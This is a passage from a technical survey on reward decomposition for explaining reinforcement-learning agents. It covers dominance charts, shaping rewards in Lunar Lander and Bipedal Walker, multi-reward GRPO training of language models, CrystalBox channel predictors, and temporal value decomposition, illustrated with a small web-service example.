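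At step 13, the explanation for the revenue flag would be that revenue favored adding a server, but that doing nothing was more important for satisfaction. This is misleading, because satisfaction alone did not make doing nothing better than adding a server. The problem comes from filling the template's last gap with the dominant channel, if "dominant" means having the largest share of the column.

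In the small web service, satisfaction has the largest share of the Keep column, but its own value is highest for Add. If XRL-DINE flagged satisfaction, the text would give it both as the reason to add a server and as the reason that keeping the present servers was more important.

The minimal sufficient explanation would explain the choice better, because it compares the chosen action with the specific action that scores highest on the flagged channel. It would give costs as the reason for the choice when satisfaction or revenue is flagged, and satisfaction when costs is flagged.

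### Important or uncertain?

Feit and colleagues (2022) call a flagged step an "Important Interaction", and Metzger and colleagues (2023) call it an "Uncertain Action", although the calculation is nearly the same. Feit and colleagues dropped the original word "certain" because they had changed what the measure meant. They consider an action important to a channel if its value is very different from the values of the alternatives. Metzger and colleagues define an uncertain action in almost the same way.

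That definition reverses the original meaning. Sequeira and Gervasio called an agent uncertain when its choices were spread evenly over the actions. In XRL-DINE, a channel passes the threshold when its values are uneven, which is closer to what the earlier paper called certain. Metzger and colleagues say they abandoned counts because counts make an action look certain even when others are almost as good. The new name also conflicts with this reason, since a measure meant to fix that problem would flag small differences in value, not large ones.

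"Important" is closer to how other researchers use these words. Sequeira and Gervasio describe earlier work that called states important when the values of their actions differed widely, and critical when one action was much better than the rest. Their later toolkit for deep reinforcement learning, *IxDRL* (2023), measures confidence and riskiness separately. Confidence is based on how unevenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions. Riskiness is the difference in value between the best and worst actions, which shows how much harm a wrong choice could do. XRL-DINE's threshold resembles riskiness, applied to one channel at a time.

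"Important" covers only half of the rule, because XRL-DINE doesn't flag a step where a channel has a lot at stake if the agent takes that channel's preferred action. "Contested" fits better because it includes the disagreement and doesn't imply that the agent was close to choosing differently.

### Close calls, conflicts and noise

A decision can look doubtful because two totals are close, because the channels favor different actions, or because the estimates are inaccurate. These problems can occur together but have different remedies, and the flag directly detects only conflict between channels.

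Two actions can have close totals even when the channels agree on which is better. Suppose the small web service has no visitors at night and can either keep its settings or raise the dimmer. Raising the dimmer would have no effect except to incur SWIM's penalty of 0.1, applied here to each channel. Keeping the settings then leads by 0.3 in total, the same lead that Keep had over Add. But keeping the settings scores higher in every channel, so XRL-DINE raises no flag.

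Channels can also conflict when the totals are far apart. Suppose that the same service faces a heavy surge and has these values:

| Channel value | Keep | Add | Remove |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction | 12.0 | 20.0 | 6.0 |
| Revenue | 8.5 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| Costs | −6.0 | −9.0 | −4.0 |
| Total | 14.5 | 20.0 | 10.0 |

The agent adds a server, which leads Keep by 5.5. Remove scores highest in the costs channel, where the shortfall is 5.0, so both ways of calculating inequality would flag the step at a threshold of 0.3. Yet the agent would add a server even without the costs channel. The flag correctly shows that the decision gives up savings, but an engineer who read it as uncertainty might train the agent for longer, when only a change to the reward or the available actions could remove the conflict.

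The lead and the largest shortfall together distinguish these cases:

| Situation | Lead over the runner-up | Largest shortfall in a channel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No visitors at night | 0.3 | 0 |
| Original example | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Heavy surge | 5.5 | 5.0 |

Neither number shows whether the estimates are accurate enough to trust. Suppose each channel value in the original example has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Comparing two totals involves six values, so the error in the comparison has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{6} \times 0.1 \approx 0.24$, which is almost as large as Keep's lead. Comparing two actions within one channel involves only two values, so the standard deviation is about 0.14. The satisfaction channel's 0.2 advantage for Add could then easily be due to chance.

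Errors of this kind can often change an agent's choices. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied two agents that learn action values with neural networks while playing Atari games. In a typical run, a single update of the network changed the greedy action in about 10% of all states. More than 50 practitioners were asked how many updates such a change would take, and their median answer was 1,000. Late in training, after the agents' performance had levelled off, each update still changed the greedy action in about 5% of states. These changes were less frequent when the gap between the best and second-best action was larger, and an algorithm that widens the gap reduced them substantially.

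One of the two agents used Double DQN, the algorithm Feit and colleagues built theirs on. Schaul and colleagues didn't measure separate channels, so a channel's preferred action may change at a different rate. But the SWIM agent keeps learning while the service runs, so an update to its neural network could make a flag appear or vanish without any real change in the traffic. An update could also explain why the agent added a server right after step 13, since adding one had been a close second.

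An engineer can test whether a flagged conflict between channels is noise by giving the same state to several recently saved copies of the network. If a channel's preferred action differs between copies, the flag is probably noise. If every channel's preferred action stays the same but the agent's choice differs, the conflict is real and the actions' total values are too close to separate. Copies from a single training run can share a mistake, so comparing agents trained separately from scratch would be a stronger test.

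Sequeira and Gervasio separately measure randomness in the environment, or "stochasticity", by how much the outcome can vary when an agent repeats the same action in the same state. An agent managing a web service can't predict exactly how many visitors will arrive in the next minute, however long it trains. Its action values are averages over possible outcomes, so it can have accurate values and a clear preference even when the result of a particular decision is hard to predict.

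## What lopsided decisions reveal about a reward function

A decision is lopsided if one channel supplies most of the displayed support for the chosen action. The literature on reward decomposition calls this "biased" action selection, but the term does not imply that the decision is flawed.

The web service's agent makes a lopsided decision during the heavy surge, when it adds a server. In the relative chart, satisfaction supplies 14.0 of the 15.0 points in the Add column, or 93%. The choice of baseline doesn't explain this, because satisfaction also provides nearly all of Add's advantage over Keep: 8.0, compared with 0.5 from revenue. (Costs count against Add by 3.0.)

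The designer may have intended this imbalance, as Feit and colleagues did when they gave satisfaction the largest weight. It may also be an accident of scale, if the designer recorded costs in thousands of dollars without considering how they would compare with satisfaction scores. Or the code may contain a mistake, such as counting the same delay twice. These cases can look the same in the chart because it shows only weighted values. For example, satisfaction values of 20.0, 12.0 and 6.0 with a weight of 1 look the same as values of 5.0, 3.0 and 1.5 with a weight of 4.

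The situation can make a decision lopsided too. During a surge, the number of servers strongly affects waiting times, so satisfaction would dominate under many reasonable reward functions. A channel that dominates in nearly every state is better evidence about the reward, but an engineer still has to know what the designer wanted. Metzger and colleagues point out that a reward that accurately reflects the trade-offs between goals is hard to write, and that modelling it too closely on reality may slow learning. Designers therefore sometimes reward things they don't ultimately care about, and those rewards can dominate the agent's choices.

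### Shaping rewards in Lunar Lander

Juozapaitis and colleagues found an example in Lunar Lander, where a safe landing earns 100 points and a crash loses 100. They made each shaping reward, which is added to speed up learning, a separate component. Their drDQN and deep drSARSA agents both learned to land safely and consistently.

The researchers then took a state near the landing pad and compared firing the main engine with doing nothing. The minimal sufficient explanation consisted mainly of the shaping rewards for speed and distance. The rewards for landing or not crashing hardly mattered, although the researchers had expected avoiding a crash to matter most. They report generally seeing the same pattern at other decision points but don't give a count.

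MacGlashan and colleagues later saw a similar pattern in averages over ten training runs of SAC-D on a version of Lunar Lander with continuous actions. They measured fractional influence, which is based on how steeply each channel's value changes around the agent's action. The channels for position, angle and speed kept a large influence throughout training. The crash channel's influence started high and then fell, which suggests that the agent first learned to avoid crashing. The landing reward contributed little at the start of training, and several other channels never had much influence. The researchers saw a possible over-reliance on shaping rewards and thought the weak channels might be unnecessary or need more attention.

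The pattern therefore isn't limited to one state or one algorithm, but it may not be a fault. Designers add shaping rewards to steer step-by-step choices. The landing reward arrives once, at the end, while speed and distance change at every step. The agents that Juozapaitis and colleagues examined landed safely, even though shaping rewards governed their choices.

Any agent that lands well can also be expected to have a small crash channel, because channel values assume that the agent returns to its usual policy after one step, and a competent lander can usually correct for one bad step. Suppose that doing nothing for one step raises the chance of a crash from 1.0% to 1.2%. This lowers the crash channel's value by at most 0.2 points, even though the penalty for a crash is 100 points. Influence has the same limitation, because it measures the effect of a small change in the current action.

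Still, the dominance of the shaping rewards is some cause for concern. A potential-based shaping reward, $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$, shouldn't affect an agent's choices once its estimates are accurate. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) proved in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* that, in tasks that never end, such a reward also preserves the ranking of any two ways of behaving with the same distribution of starting states.

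Lunar Lander's shaping reward doesn't quite have this form. The simulator pays the plain change in the score, $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$, without the discount factor. The terms then no longer cancel when the agent discounts the future:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1}\,\Phi(s_t)$$

The last term is a weighted average of the scores of all future states, so it depends on what the agent does and gives it a lasting incentive to stay slow, upright and close to the pad, as well as to land. The end of an episode leaves a further remainder. This incentive probably explains part of the dominance that both groups saw. Testing whether the incentive does any harm would require correcting or removing the shaping reward, retraining the agent and comparing the landings, which neither group reports doing.

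### A penalty that kept a walker standing still

In Bipedal Walker Hardcore, by contrast, a dominant channel slowed learning. The agent has to make a two-legged robot walk over obstacles. It earns reward for moving forward, loses reward for falling, and loses a little for using its motors or moving its head. An untrained agent is far more likely to fall than to walk, so it learns about the penalty for falling long before the reward for walking. It can avoid the penalty by standing still, but then it never discovers the reward.

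MacGlashan and colleagues found that early in training, the failure channel had much more influence than the forward channel, and the predicted value of the forward channel was close to zero. They inferred that the agent wasn't moving in many episodes. As its performance improved, the forward channel became the more influential one.

To fix this, the researchers started the failure weight at 0.01 and raised it to 1 during training. SAC-D's channel values don't include the weights, so the penalty channel can keep learning to estimate the penalty for falling while that penalty has little effect on the policy. The estimate is then available when the weight rises.

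Across ten trials, the agent trained with this schedule made significantly more forward progress over the first 200,000 training steps than the agent with a constant weight. The forward channel dominated from early on. The constant-weight agent eventually learned a good policy too, so the schedule was only shown to speed up early learning.

Anyone who wants to repeat the experiment should check the schedule first. The appendix gives the weight after $t$ training steps as

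$$w_{\text{failure}}(t) = \tanh\big(\beta\,|t-\tau|_+\big), \qquad \tau = 100,\quad \beta = 0.0004$$

where $|x|_+$ equals $x$, or 0.01 if $x$ is negative. MacGlashan and colleagues write that the weight came close to 1 after a million steps. With these constants, however, it would pass 0.99 after about 6,700 steps, and its starting value would be 0.000004 instead of 0.01. Either the constants or the unit of $t$ must be different from what the appendix states.

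The same channel can dominate for good reasons in an agent that has learned to walk. When the researchers plotted influence over a single run through the course, the forward channel dominated nearly everywhere, but the failure channel dominated at two points. At the first, the robot was at risk of falling into a pit, and the forward channel became dominant again once the robot steadied itself. At the second, the robot got stuck. The researchers concluded that the agent chooses to stand rather than fall if it can't move forward, and that it might need more exploration if there was a way past the obstacle.

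The failure channel's dominance was useful at the pit, possibly a sign of insufficient training at the obstacle, and a hindrance at the start of training. The researchers could not have distinguished these cases using the influence plot alone. They also had to look at what the robot was doing and what rewards it had received.

### Changing the reward and training again

These examples suggest that an engineer can repair a reward function by checking which channels dominate the agent's choices, changing a weight or redefining a channel, then retraining the agent and checking again. MacGlashan and colleagues recommend such targeted changes over the usual trial and error, in which designers vary some part of the agent and hope it improves.

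Recalculating the chart with new weights can't replace retraining, because the channel values are still those of the old policy. The last row of this table shows invented values for an agent retrained after the web service's designer halves the weight on costs.

| | Total for Keep | Total for Add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original weight on costs (1) | 23.0 | 22.7 |
| Same channel values, new weight (0.5) | 26.0 | 26.1 |
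| After retraining with the new weight | 26.8 | 26.7 |

Adding a server scores higher than Keep in the recalculated chart, but the retrained agent chooses Keep. With cheaper servers, its new policy adds one sooner whenever traffic rises, so it loses less by waiting now. The chart's values are based on the old policy, which was slower to add servers, so they make Keep look worse than it is for the new agent.

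The recalculated totals are a lower limit on a perfectly retrained agent's totals, because that agent could always go back to the old policy. But some totals can rise more than others, as they do here, and change which action is best.

*Strategy Masking* (2025) applies adjustable weights, called a mask, to an agent's channel values. A negative weight on a channel punishes the agent for whatever that channel rewards. If the mask is applied during training, the agent learns values for the behaviour that the mask produces. Changing the mask after training immediately changes the agent's choices but not its channel values.

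Retraining takes a lot of computation, even when software redesigns the reward. *RDA* (2026) describes a system that uses a vision-language model to write reward functions, evaluate the resulting behaviour and revise the rewards. The system works better with more candidate rewards, but each candidate needs a full round of training.

Chance can also affect the result of a single retraining run. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) reports training agents in four environments with every combination of five reward functions written by a language model and five random seeds. A seed is a number that determines the chance events in training. Whether the reward or the seed mattered more seemed to depend on the type of task, but the uncertainty was too large for a precise ranking. An engineer who changes a weight and gets a better agent should therefore repeat the training with several seeds before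 attributing the improvement to the new weight.

Designers can detect some faults in a reward function before training. Muslimani and colleagues compare how a reward function ranks examples of behaviour with how a person ranks them. In their driving example, a successful drive has a return of 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A driver who succeeds nine times out of ten and otherwise crashes has an expected return of 4, so the reward function ranks this driver above a parked car. Most people would presumably prefer the parked car. The ranking would reverse only if the crash return were below −90.

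The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones. Without ties, it is the number of pairs ranked in the same order minus the number ranked in different orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Someone who disagrees with the reward function only about how to rank the parked car and the risky driver agrees on five of the six pairs, which gives a coefficient of 0.67. In a study with 11 practitioners, access to the coefficient increased their success rate at choosing reward functions that produced good agents by 41%. Because the coefficient evaluates the reward as a whole, it can show that something is wrong, but the engineer still has to find which channel is responsible.

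### Language models trained on several rewards

Developers of language models face similar problems because they often train a model on several rewards at once, such as rewards for the correctness, format and length of its answers. Much of this work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of responses. The algorithm calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes responses with a high advantage more likely.

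GRPO does not learn action values, so there are no channel values to chart. Researchers can record how each reward changes during training and how much it contributes to an update. These records measure the training signal, but they don't show which reward led a trained model to choose a particular word, or the expected reward for another word.

They do show how a reward can dominate by accident. If $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation of reward $c$ within the group, $\sigma$ is that of the total, and $A_c$ is the advantage calculated from reward $c$ alone, then

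$$A = \sum_c \frac{\sigma_c}{\sigma}\,A_c$$

A reward that varies more therefore has more influence, whatever the designer intended. With three independent rewards whose standard deviations are 3, 1 and 1, the factors are about 0.90, 0.30 and 0.30. *AeSlides* (2026), a paper on training models to lay out presentation slides, reports that a reward already dominates training when its standard deviation is roughly three times that of the others.

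To prevent this, *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) calculates a separate advantage for each reward before adding them up. But the easiest reward still dominated, even with the rewards on equal scales. When *GDPO* trained models to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens (pieces of words), a 1.5-billion-parameter model earned the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness dropped at first. In a larger model, reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on a set of competition problems by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference.

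Changing the reward so that a short answer earned the length reward only if it was also correct worked better. With GDPO, accuracy on the same problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3% (it was 85.6% before training). *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account, explains that a plain sum is vulnerable because it adds each component whether or not the answer is correct. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, similarly recommends using correctness as a filter for several kinds of programming task.

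This repair can improve training but may make a reward decomposition chart harder to interpret. A conditional length reward no longer measures length alone, so the chart for an agent with channel values could show a large length bar because an action makes a correct answer more likely.

Designers can also adjust the weights during training, as they could for the walking robot. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, trained models to call software tools and found that the correctness reward levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, before the format reward had risen much. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) describes the opposite order in image classification, where the format reward may level off early and dilute the accuracy reward. Designers therefore can't assume that format is always easier to learn.

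SAW gives more weight to rewards that still vary a lot between responses, relative to their average. Under GRPO, this raised tool-calling accuracy from 32.55% to 33.53% in the smaller of two models, but only from 36.27% to 36.35% in the larger one. The measure also depends on the baseline, as dominance charts do. Correctness scores run from −3 to 3, so the method first shifts them above zero. If the average is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.5, adding 3 to every score lowers the ratio of standard deviation to average from 0.25 to 0.10, although the responses differ as much as before.

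Two recent methods trace training signals to single tokens. In *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) run a model's response through the model again, with and without the information that a reward's checker uses. Tokens whose predicted probabilities change most receive more of that reward's advantage. *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026) splits each training update into the effects of the reward, a penalty for drifting from the original model, and a limit on the size of updates. It then estimates how much each effect suppressed words that express sentiment. This comes closest to a dominance chart for a language model, but it explains how training changed a word's probability, whereas a dominance chart compares the future rewards an agent expects from its options.

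## Explaining agents trained on a single reward, and adding inputs and timing

A dominance chart needs a value for every channel and action, and most trained agents don't have these. An ordinary Q-learning agent stores only each action's total value. Algorithms for continuous actions often train a critic, but it also estimates only the total unless the designer splits it by channel, as in SAC-D. Retraining with separate channels would produce the missing values, but they would describe a new agent, which might behave differently from the one in use.

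If the reward code still computes the parts separately, researchers can measure how much of each part the trained agent goes on to collect. If only the total is available, an algorithm also has to learn how to divide it into parts.

### Predicting the channels of a finished controller

Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska (2024), in *CrystalBox*, built a predictor of channel values for controllers that operators can't afford to alter. It needs the finished policy, a reward with known parts, and a simulator. The procedure has three steps:

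1. Run the policy in the simulator and record the reward in each channel. Some runs follow the policy throughout. Others start with an exploratory action, so that the data also cover actions the policy would reject.
2. For each state and action, add up the discounted rewards that followed in each channel.
3. Train a neural network to predict these sums. Its input is the policy network's own internal summary of the state, together with the action.

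This gives a predicted value for each channel under any action, which is enough to build a dominance chart or an RDX. The method also works with continuous actions.

Each recorded sum is an unbiased but noisy sample of the true channel value. Suppose that in the small web service, the satisfaction collected after a given state and action has a standard deviation of 5 across runs because traffic varies. Measuring the 0.2 difference between Keep and Add with a standard error of 0.1 would take 5,000 independent runs for each action, since $5\sqrt{2/5000} = 0.1$. Replaying the same traffic after both actions would take fewer runs, because much of the noise would cancel. The network also reduces noise by pooling runs from similar states, but it may blur small differences between those states.

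Patel and colleagues designed the method for "input-driven" environments, where much of what happens depends on outside conditions such as the speed of an internet connection. If $z$ stands for these conditions, the chance of reaching a particular next state and condition is

$$P_s(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, z_{t+1})\;P_z(z_{t+1} \mid z_t)$$

The simulator supplies the first factor. Nobody has a good model of the second factor, so the method replays traces, which are recordings of real or artificially generated conditions.

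The second factor doesn't contain the action, so the method assumes that the agent can't influence the outside conditions. This would be false for the web service if slow pages drove visitors away, but the recorded visitors would keep arriving whatever the agent did. The method also relies on informative rewards at every step. In chess or a maze, where the reward may come only at the end, the sums would be much noisier.

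### Video streaming and internet traffic

Patel and colleagues tested the method on two controllers. One chooses the quality of each few-second chunk of a streamed video. Its reward increases with quality and decreases with changes in quality and stalling. The other sets the rate at which a computer sends data, and its reward combines throughput, latency and loss.

In one example, the video controller chose medium quality in one state and high quality in another, although the recent history of the connection was much the same. The researchers first tried LIME, a common method for finding the inputs that most influence a model's output. It picked out recent transmission times, chunk sizes and the video buffer for both actions in both states, so it couldn't explain the difference. The predicted channel values showed that high quality had an expected stalling penalty in the first state but not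 in the second.

The researchers measured accuracy by comparing the predictions with the rewards the controllers collected on traces held back from training. They also tested two alternatives that simulate the future when queried, using either a random training trace or one that resembles recent conditions. CrystalBox had the lowest errors in all three channels of both tasks, for both chosen and rejected actions. It answered in under 10 milliseconds, while the alternatives took 50 to 250.

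According to the extended version, *CrystalBox* (2023), this advantage shrank when the researchers included all the video traces. Most of the recorded connections were much faster than the best video quality requires, so the typical error could be low even if predictions were poor for the slow connections where stalling matters. A test of alerts partly answers this concern, because the predictor caught most long stalls with few false alarms and the alternatives caught none.

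The researchers also used the predictions to adjust a reward. Their video controller sometimes lowered the quality even when the connection seemed good. For each such state, they compared the predictions for lowering the quality and keeping it steady, and the channel whose predictions differed most was considered dominant. When stalling had a weight of 100, it was dominant in most of these decisions. With weights of 25 and 10, the controller lowered the quality less often, and stalling was dominant less often.

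However, the largest absolute difference can point to the wrong channel. If an action has advantages of 0.5 and 0.4 and a drawback of 0.6, the drawback is the largest difference, but it counts against the choice. Looking only at channels that favour the chosen action would avoid this.

CrystalBox's main weakness as an explanation is that the controller never uses its predictions, whereas a drQ agent bases its choice on its channel values. CrystalBox estimates what will follow from each action. If a controller raised the video quality because it underestimated the risk of a stall, an accurate predictor would show a large stalling penalty for that choice, and perhaps a higher total for another action. This would help an engineer find the mistake, but it wouldn't show why the controller made it.

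Training a traffic controller and its predictor together didn't work well either. When Patel and colleagues tried it, giving more weight to the controller made the predictions worse, and giving more weight to the predictor made the controller worse without improving the predictions. They suggest that the predictor had to follow a policy that kept changing.

*TalkToAgent* uses a language model to split the reward code into components. It then simulates what follows an action and adds up the rewards for each component, without using a trained predictor. The agent does not need retraining, but the simulator has to be available whenever someone asks for an explanation.

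### Learning a split from the total reward

In some environments, the agent receives only the total reward, not its separate components. In *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2019) train an agent that learns to split the total into components while it learns to act. The designer chooses only the number of components.

For each action, the network outputs one probability distribution per channel, which covers the possible future rewards in that channel. The algorithm combines these into a distribution for the total, as if the channels were independent. They usually aren't, but a version that modelled their dependence did much worse. Training then minimises

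$$L = D\big(\text{target},\, Z(s,a)\big) - \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} D\big(Z(s,a_i),\, Z(s,a_j)\big)$$

Here $Z(s,a)$ is the predicted distribution of the total return, $D$ measures how much two distributions differ, and $a_i$ is the action that channel $i$ ranks highest. The first term makes the predicted total accurate. The second, weighted by $\lambda = 0.0001$, pushes the channels to rank actions with different consequences highest. Without the second term, the network could split every reward in half or put everything into one channel.

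Neither term requires a channel to correspond to anything a person would recognise. The table shows two ways to split the web service's totals into two channels. The first combines satisfaction and revenue into "benefits", and the second uses invented numbers.

| Split | Keep | Add | Remove |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benefits | 29.0 | 29.5 | 27.0 |
| Costs | −6.0 | −6.8 | −5.7 |
| Channel A | 12.0 | 13.0 | 9.0 |
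| Channel B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 12.3 |

Both splits give totals of 23.0, 22.7 and 21.3, and in both, one channel has its highest value for Add and the other for Remove. If the distributions of the totals are also the same, the two splits get the same score. But channel B can't represent costs, because its values are positive.

In practice, the learned channels can still be interpretable. Lin and colleagues trained a two-channel agent on Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine shoots sharks, rescues divers and has to surface for oxygen. One channel supplied most of the reward when the submarine was near the surface, and the other did when it shot sharks. An agent that followed only the second channel soon ran out of oxygen. With two or three channels, the method also outperformed Rainbow, a strong standard algorithm, on the six Atari games they tested.

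The researchers named these channels only after watching the game. The first combines rescuing divers with refilling oxygen, which a designer would probably have kept separate. Lin and colleagues call the sub-rewards "arbitrary" because training constrains only their total. They calculate each sub-reward afterwards by subtracting the channel's discounted next value from its current value. A learned channel may therefore not predict any quantity that the game awards, and an engineer can't check it against a record of past rewards.

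### What in the state matters to each channel

A bar for satisfaction doesn't show whether the agent expects users to be satisfied because traffic is light or because many servers are running. Researchers have combined channel values with methods that trace a network's output back to its inputs.

Explanations of agents that take images as input often use a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most influence an output. Lin and colleagues made one for each channel $i$ by calculating how steeply $Q_i(s,a^*)$ changes with each pixel, where $a^*$ is the chosen action. In Seaquest, one channel's map highlighted the oxygen supply, and the other's highlighted sharks and places where sharks were likely to appear.

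Such a map explains the height of a bar but may not explain why the agent chose one action over another. If heavier traffic lowers satisfaction equally under Keep, Add and Remove, the request rate will stand out in all three maps without affecting the agent's preference. Mapping the difference $Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$ would solve this, just as an RDX avoids the baseline problem of a dominance chart.

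The maps can also highlight the wrong things. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on Gopher, a game in which a farmer protects carrots by hitting a gopher and filling its holes. The map for the hole-filling channel's value highlighted the scoreboard. The score changes because the farmer fills a hole, so it can't be a reason to expect the reward. Lu and colleagues also trained the network to predict the immediate reward in each channel. Maps of these predictions highlighted more relevant areas, though not precisely, and the extra task lowered the agent's performance by 7.6%.

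The scoreboard map may have been accurate if the network had learned to rely on the score. One could test this by changing the displayed score and checking whether the channel value changes.

#### Dividing each bar among the inputs

When the inputs are named quantities instead of pixels, SHAP can divide each bar into contributions from individual inputs. SHAP is a feature-attribution method that uses Shapley values, with the inputs as the players. For channel $c$ and input $f$,

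$$Q_c(s,a) = b_c(a) + \sum_f \phi_{c,f}(s,a)$$

where $b_c(a)$ is the average prediction over a set of reference states and $\phi_{c,f}$ is the input's contribution. Terra, Inam and Fersman (2022), in *BEERL*, applied this idea to Lunar Lander. Their agent had eight inputs and seven reward components, which gives 56 contributions for every action. They shortened the comparison between two actions with an MSX whose entries are pairs of inputs and components. In one state, four pairs were enough to explain why the agent fired its right engine instead of doing nothing. Two of these were the effect of the lander's horizontal position on the position reward and on the velocity reward.

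Terra and colleagues also let the designer rate in advance how relevant each input should be to each component, then score how well the inputs' contributions in the agent match those ratings. The position reward scored highest, at 0.85. The velocity reward scored lowest, at 0.69, because inputs the designer considered less relevant influenced it too much. An engineer could use a low score to choose which part of the value network to examine.

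These contributions depend on the choice of reference states, so the baseline problem applies here too. With many inputs, calculating them exactly also takes a lot of computation. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Simsek, 2025) describes this as an obstacle to using Shapley values and proposes a faster, approximate method.

#### Restricting what each channel can use

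Lu and colleagues took a different approach, which they call causal state distillation. Their network learns a mask for each channel that lets through only part of the network's internal representation of the state. In the version called R-Mask, the network has to predict the reward from the parts let through, so the mask shows which information the prediction used.

The training objective balances several aims. The masked parts must contain enough information to predict the total reward, each mask should let through as little as possible, and different masks should share little information. The representation should also stay the same when irrelevant parts of the image, such as the scoreboard, change, so someone has to know beforehand which parts are irrelevant.

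The table compares R-Mask with a version that leaves out the penalties for large and overlapping masks. The third column gives the share of decisions that stayed the same when the agent saw only the masked state.

| Game | Version | Same decision | Approximate share of state kept | Game score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gopher | Simpler | 79.9% | 0.49 | 12.5 |
| Gopher | R-Mask | 84.6% | 0.11 | 14.5 |
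| Ms. Pac-Man | Simpler | 88.2% | 0.93 | 29.7 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | R-Mask | 65.8% | 0.44 | 27.9 |

In Gopher, the smaller masks preserved more of the agent's decisions. In Ms. Pac-Man, about a third of the decisions changed, so the masks had removed information that the agent needed. Lu and colleagues say that the method has difficulty when rewards depend on one another. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating an energy pill makes the ghosts edible, so the pill matters to both channels, which conflicts with the method's attempt to separate them.

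R-Mask doesn't need to be given the separate rewards, but Lu and colleagues had to match the channels it learned to the game's rewards by hand. In a second version, Q-Mask, the agent is given the separate rewards and learns its action values from the masked state. Q-Mask scored lower than R-Mask in both games, though its masks were more accurate in a simple grid task where the researchers knew the correct masks.

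### When the agent expects each reward

Channel values also hide timing. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, give the example of a drone that can move up to reach a treasure worth 4 points or down to collect four coins worth 1 point each. With $\gamma = 0.95$, moving up has a value of 3.26 and moving down 3.52. Split by time step, the values are:

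| Action | Now | 1 step later | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

Both routes earn 4 points before discounting, so the drone prefers the coins only because most of them come sooner.

To learn such a split, Towers and colleagues gave the network one output for each of the next $N$ rewards and another for all later rewards combined. They trained each output to match the discounted prediction made from the next state, where the same rewards are one step closer. The outputs add up to the ordinary action value, so the agent can choose actions as before.

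The researchers took trained Atari agents and trained new ones to imitate them while learning the split. One set of new agents scored 399 in Breakout (the originals scored 387), 1,444 in Space Invaders (1,324) and 2,756 in Ms. Pac-Man (2,433). Training ran about 10% slower. However, the explanations describe the new agents, which may choose different actions from the originals even when their scores are similar.

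In Breakout, where a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the researchers made separate saliency maps for rewards at different times. The map for the reward one step ahead highlighted the ball, while the map for 40 steps ahead gave more weight to the bricks. A single map of the total reward would have mixed these two patterns.

Forty steps is still a short horizon for these agents. Their discount factor was 0.99, so if rewards arrived at a steady rate, about 67% of the value ($0.99^{40}$) would fall into the final output, which doesn't show when rewards are expected.

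#### Timing without a new agent

Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, split values by time without changing the policy. For each horizon $h$, a separate value $Q_h$ estimates the rewards of the first $h$ steps only. Each estimate builds on the one for the next shorter horizon, and the difference between neighbours gives the expected reward at a single step:

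$$Q_h(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\,Q_{h-1}(s',a'), \qquad \mathbb{E}[r_h] = \frac{Q_{h+1}(s,a) - Q_h(s,a)}{\gamma^h}$$

The action $a'$ comes from the policy under study, but the data can come from an agent that explores, so the method also covers actions that the policy would not select. The same calculation works for a single reward channel or for the probability of an event.

One test of the method used a simulated taxi that burns one unit of fuel per move, and each move has a 10% chance of failing because of traffic. With 10 units of fuel, the taxi was likely to pick up its passenger after 4 or 5 steps and reach the destination after 9 or 10. With 9 units, it would probably refuel first, pick up the passenger from step 18 on, and arrive between steps 23 and 29. The forecasts showed the fuel level at which the policy switched to refueling first. They also showed that a taxi starting with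 10 units risked running out at step 10, a risk that a designer could reduce by raising the penalty.

The predicted probabilities were accurate on average, with mean squared errors below 0.001. But a few predictions for rejected actions were badly wrong, even though the task was small enough to handle with a table. The largest errors ranged from about 0.2 to 0.8, depending on the event.

*TalkToAgent* also splits rewards by time, using a simulation of the most probable future. This would miss the taxi's main risk. Over ten moves, the most probable run has no traffic delays, but its probability is only $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. An explanation based on that run would show the taxi arriving on time with no chance of running out of fuel.

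Channels and timing can share one display. This table divides Keep's lead over Add in the web service into invented amounts, already discounted:

| Keep minus Add | Steps 0–4 | Steps 5–19 | Later | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Revenue | 0 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
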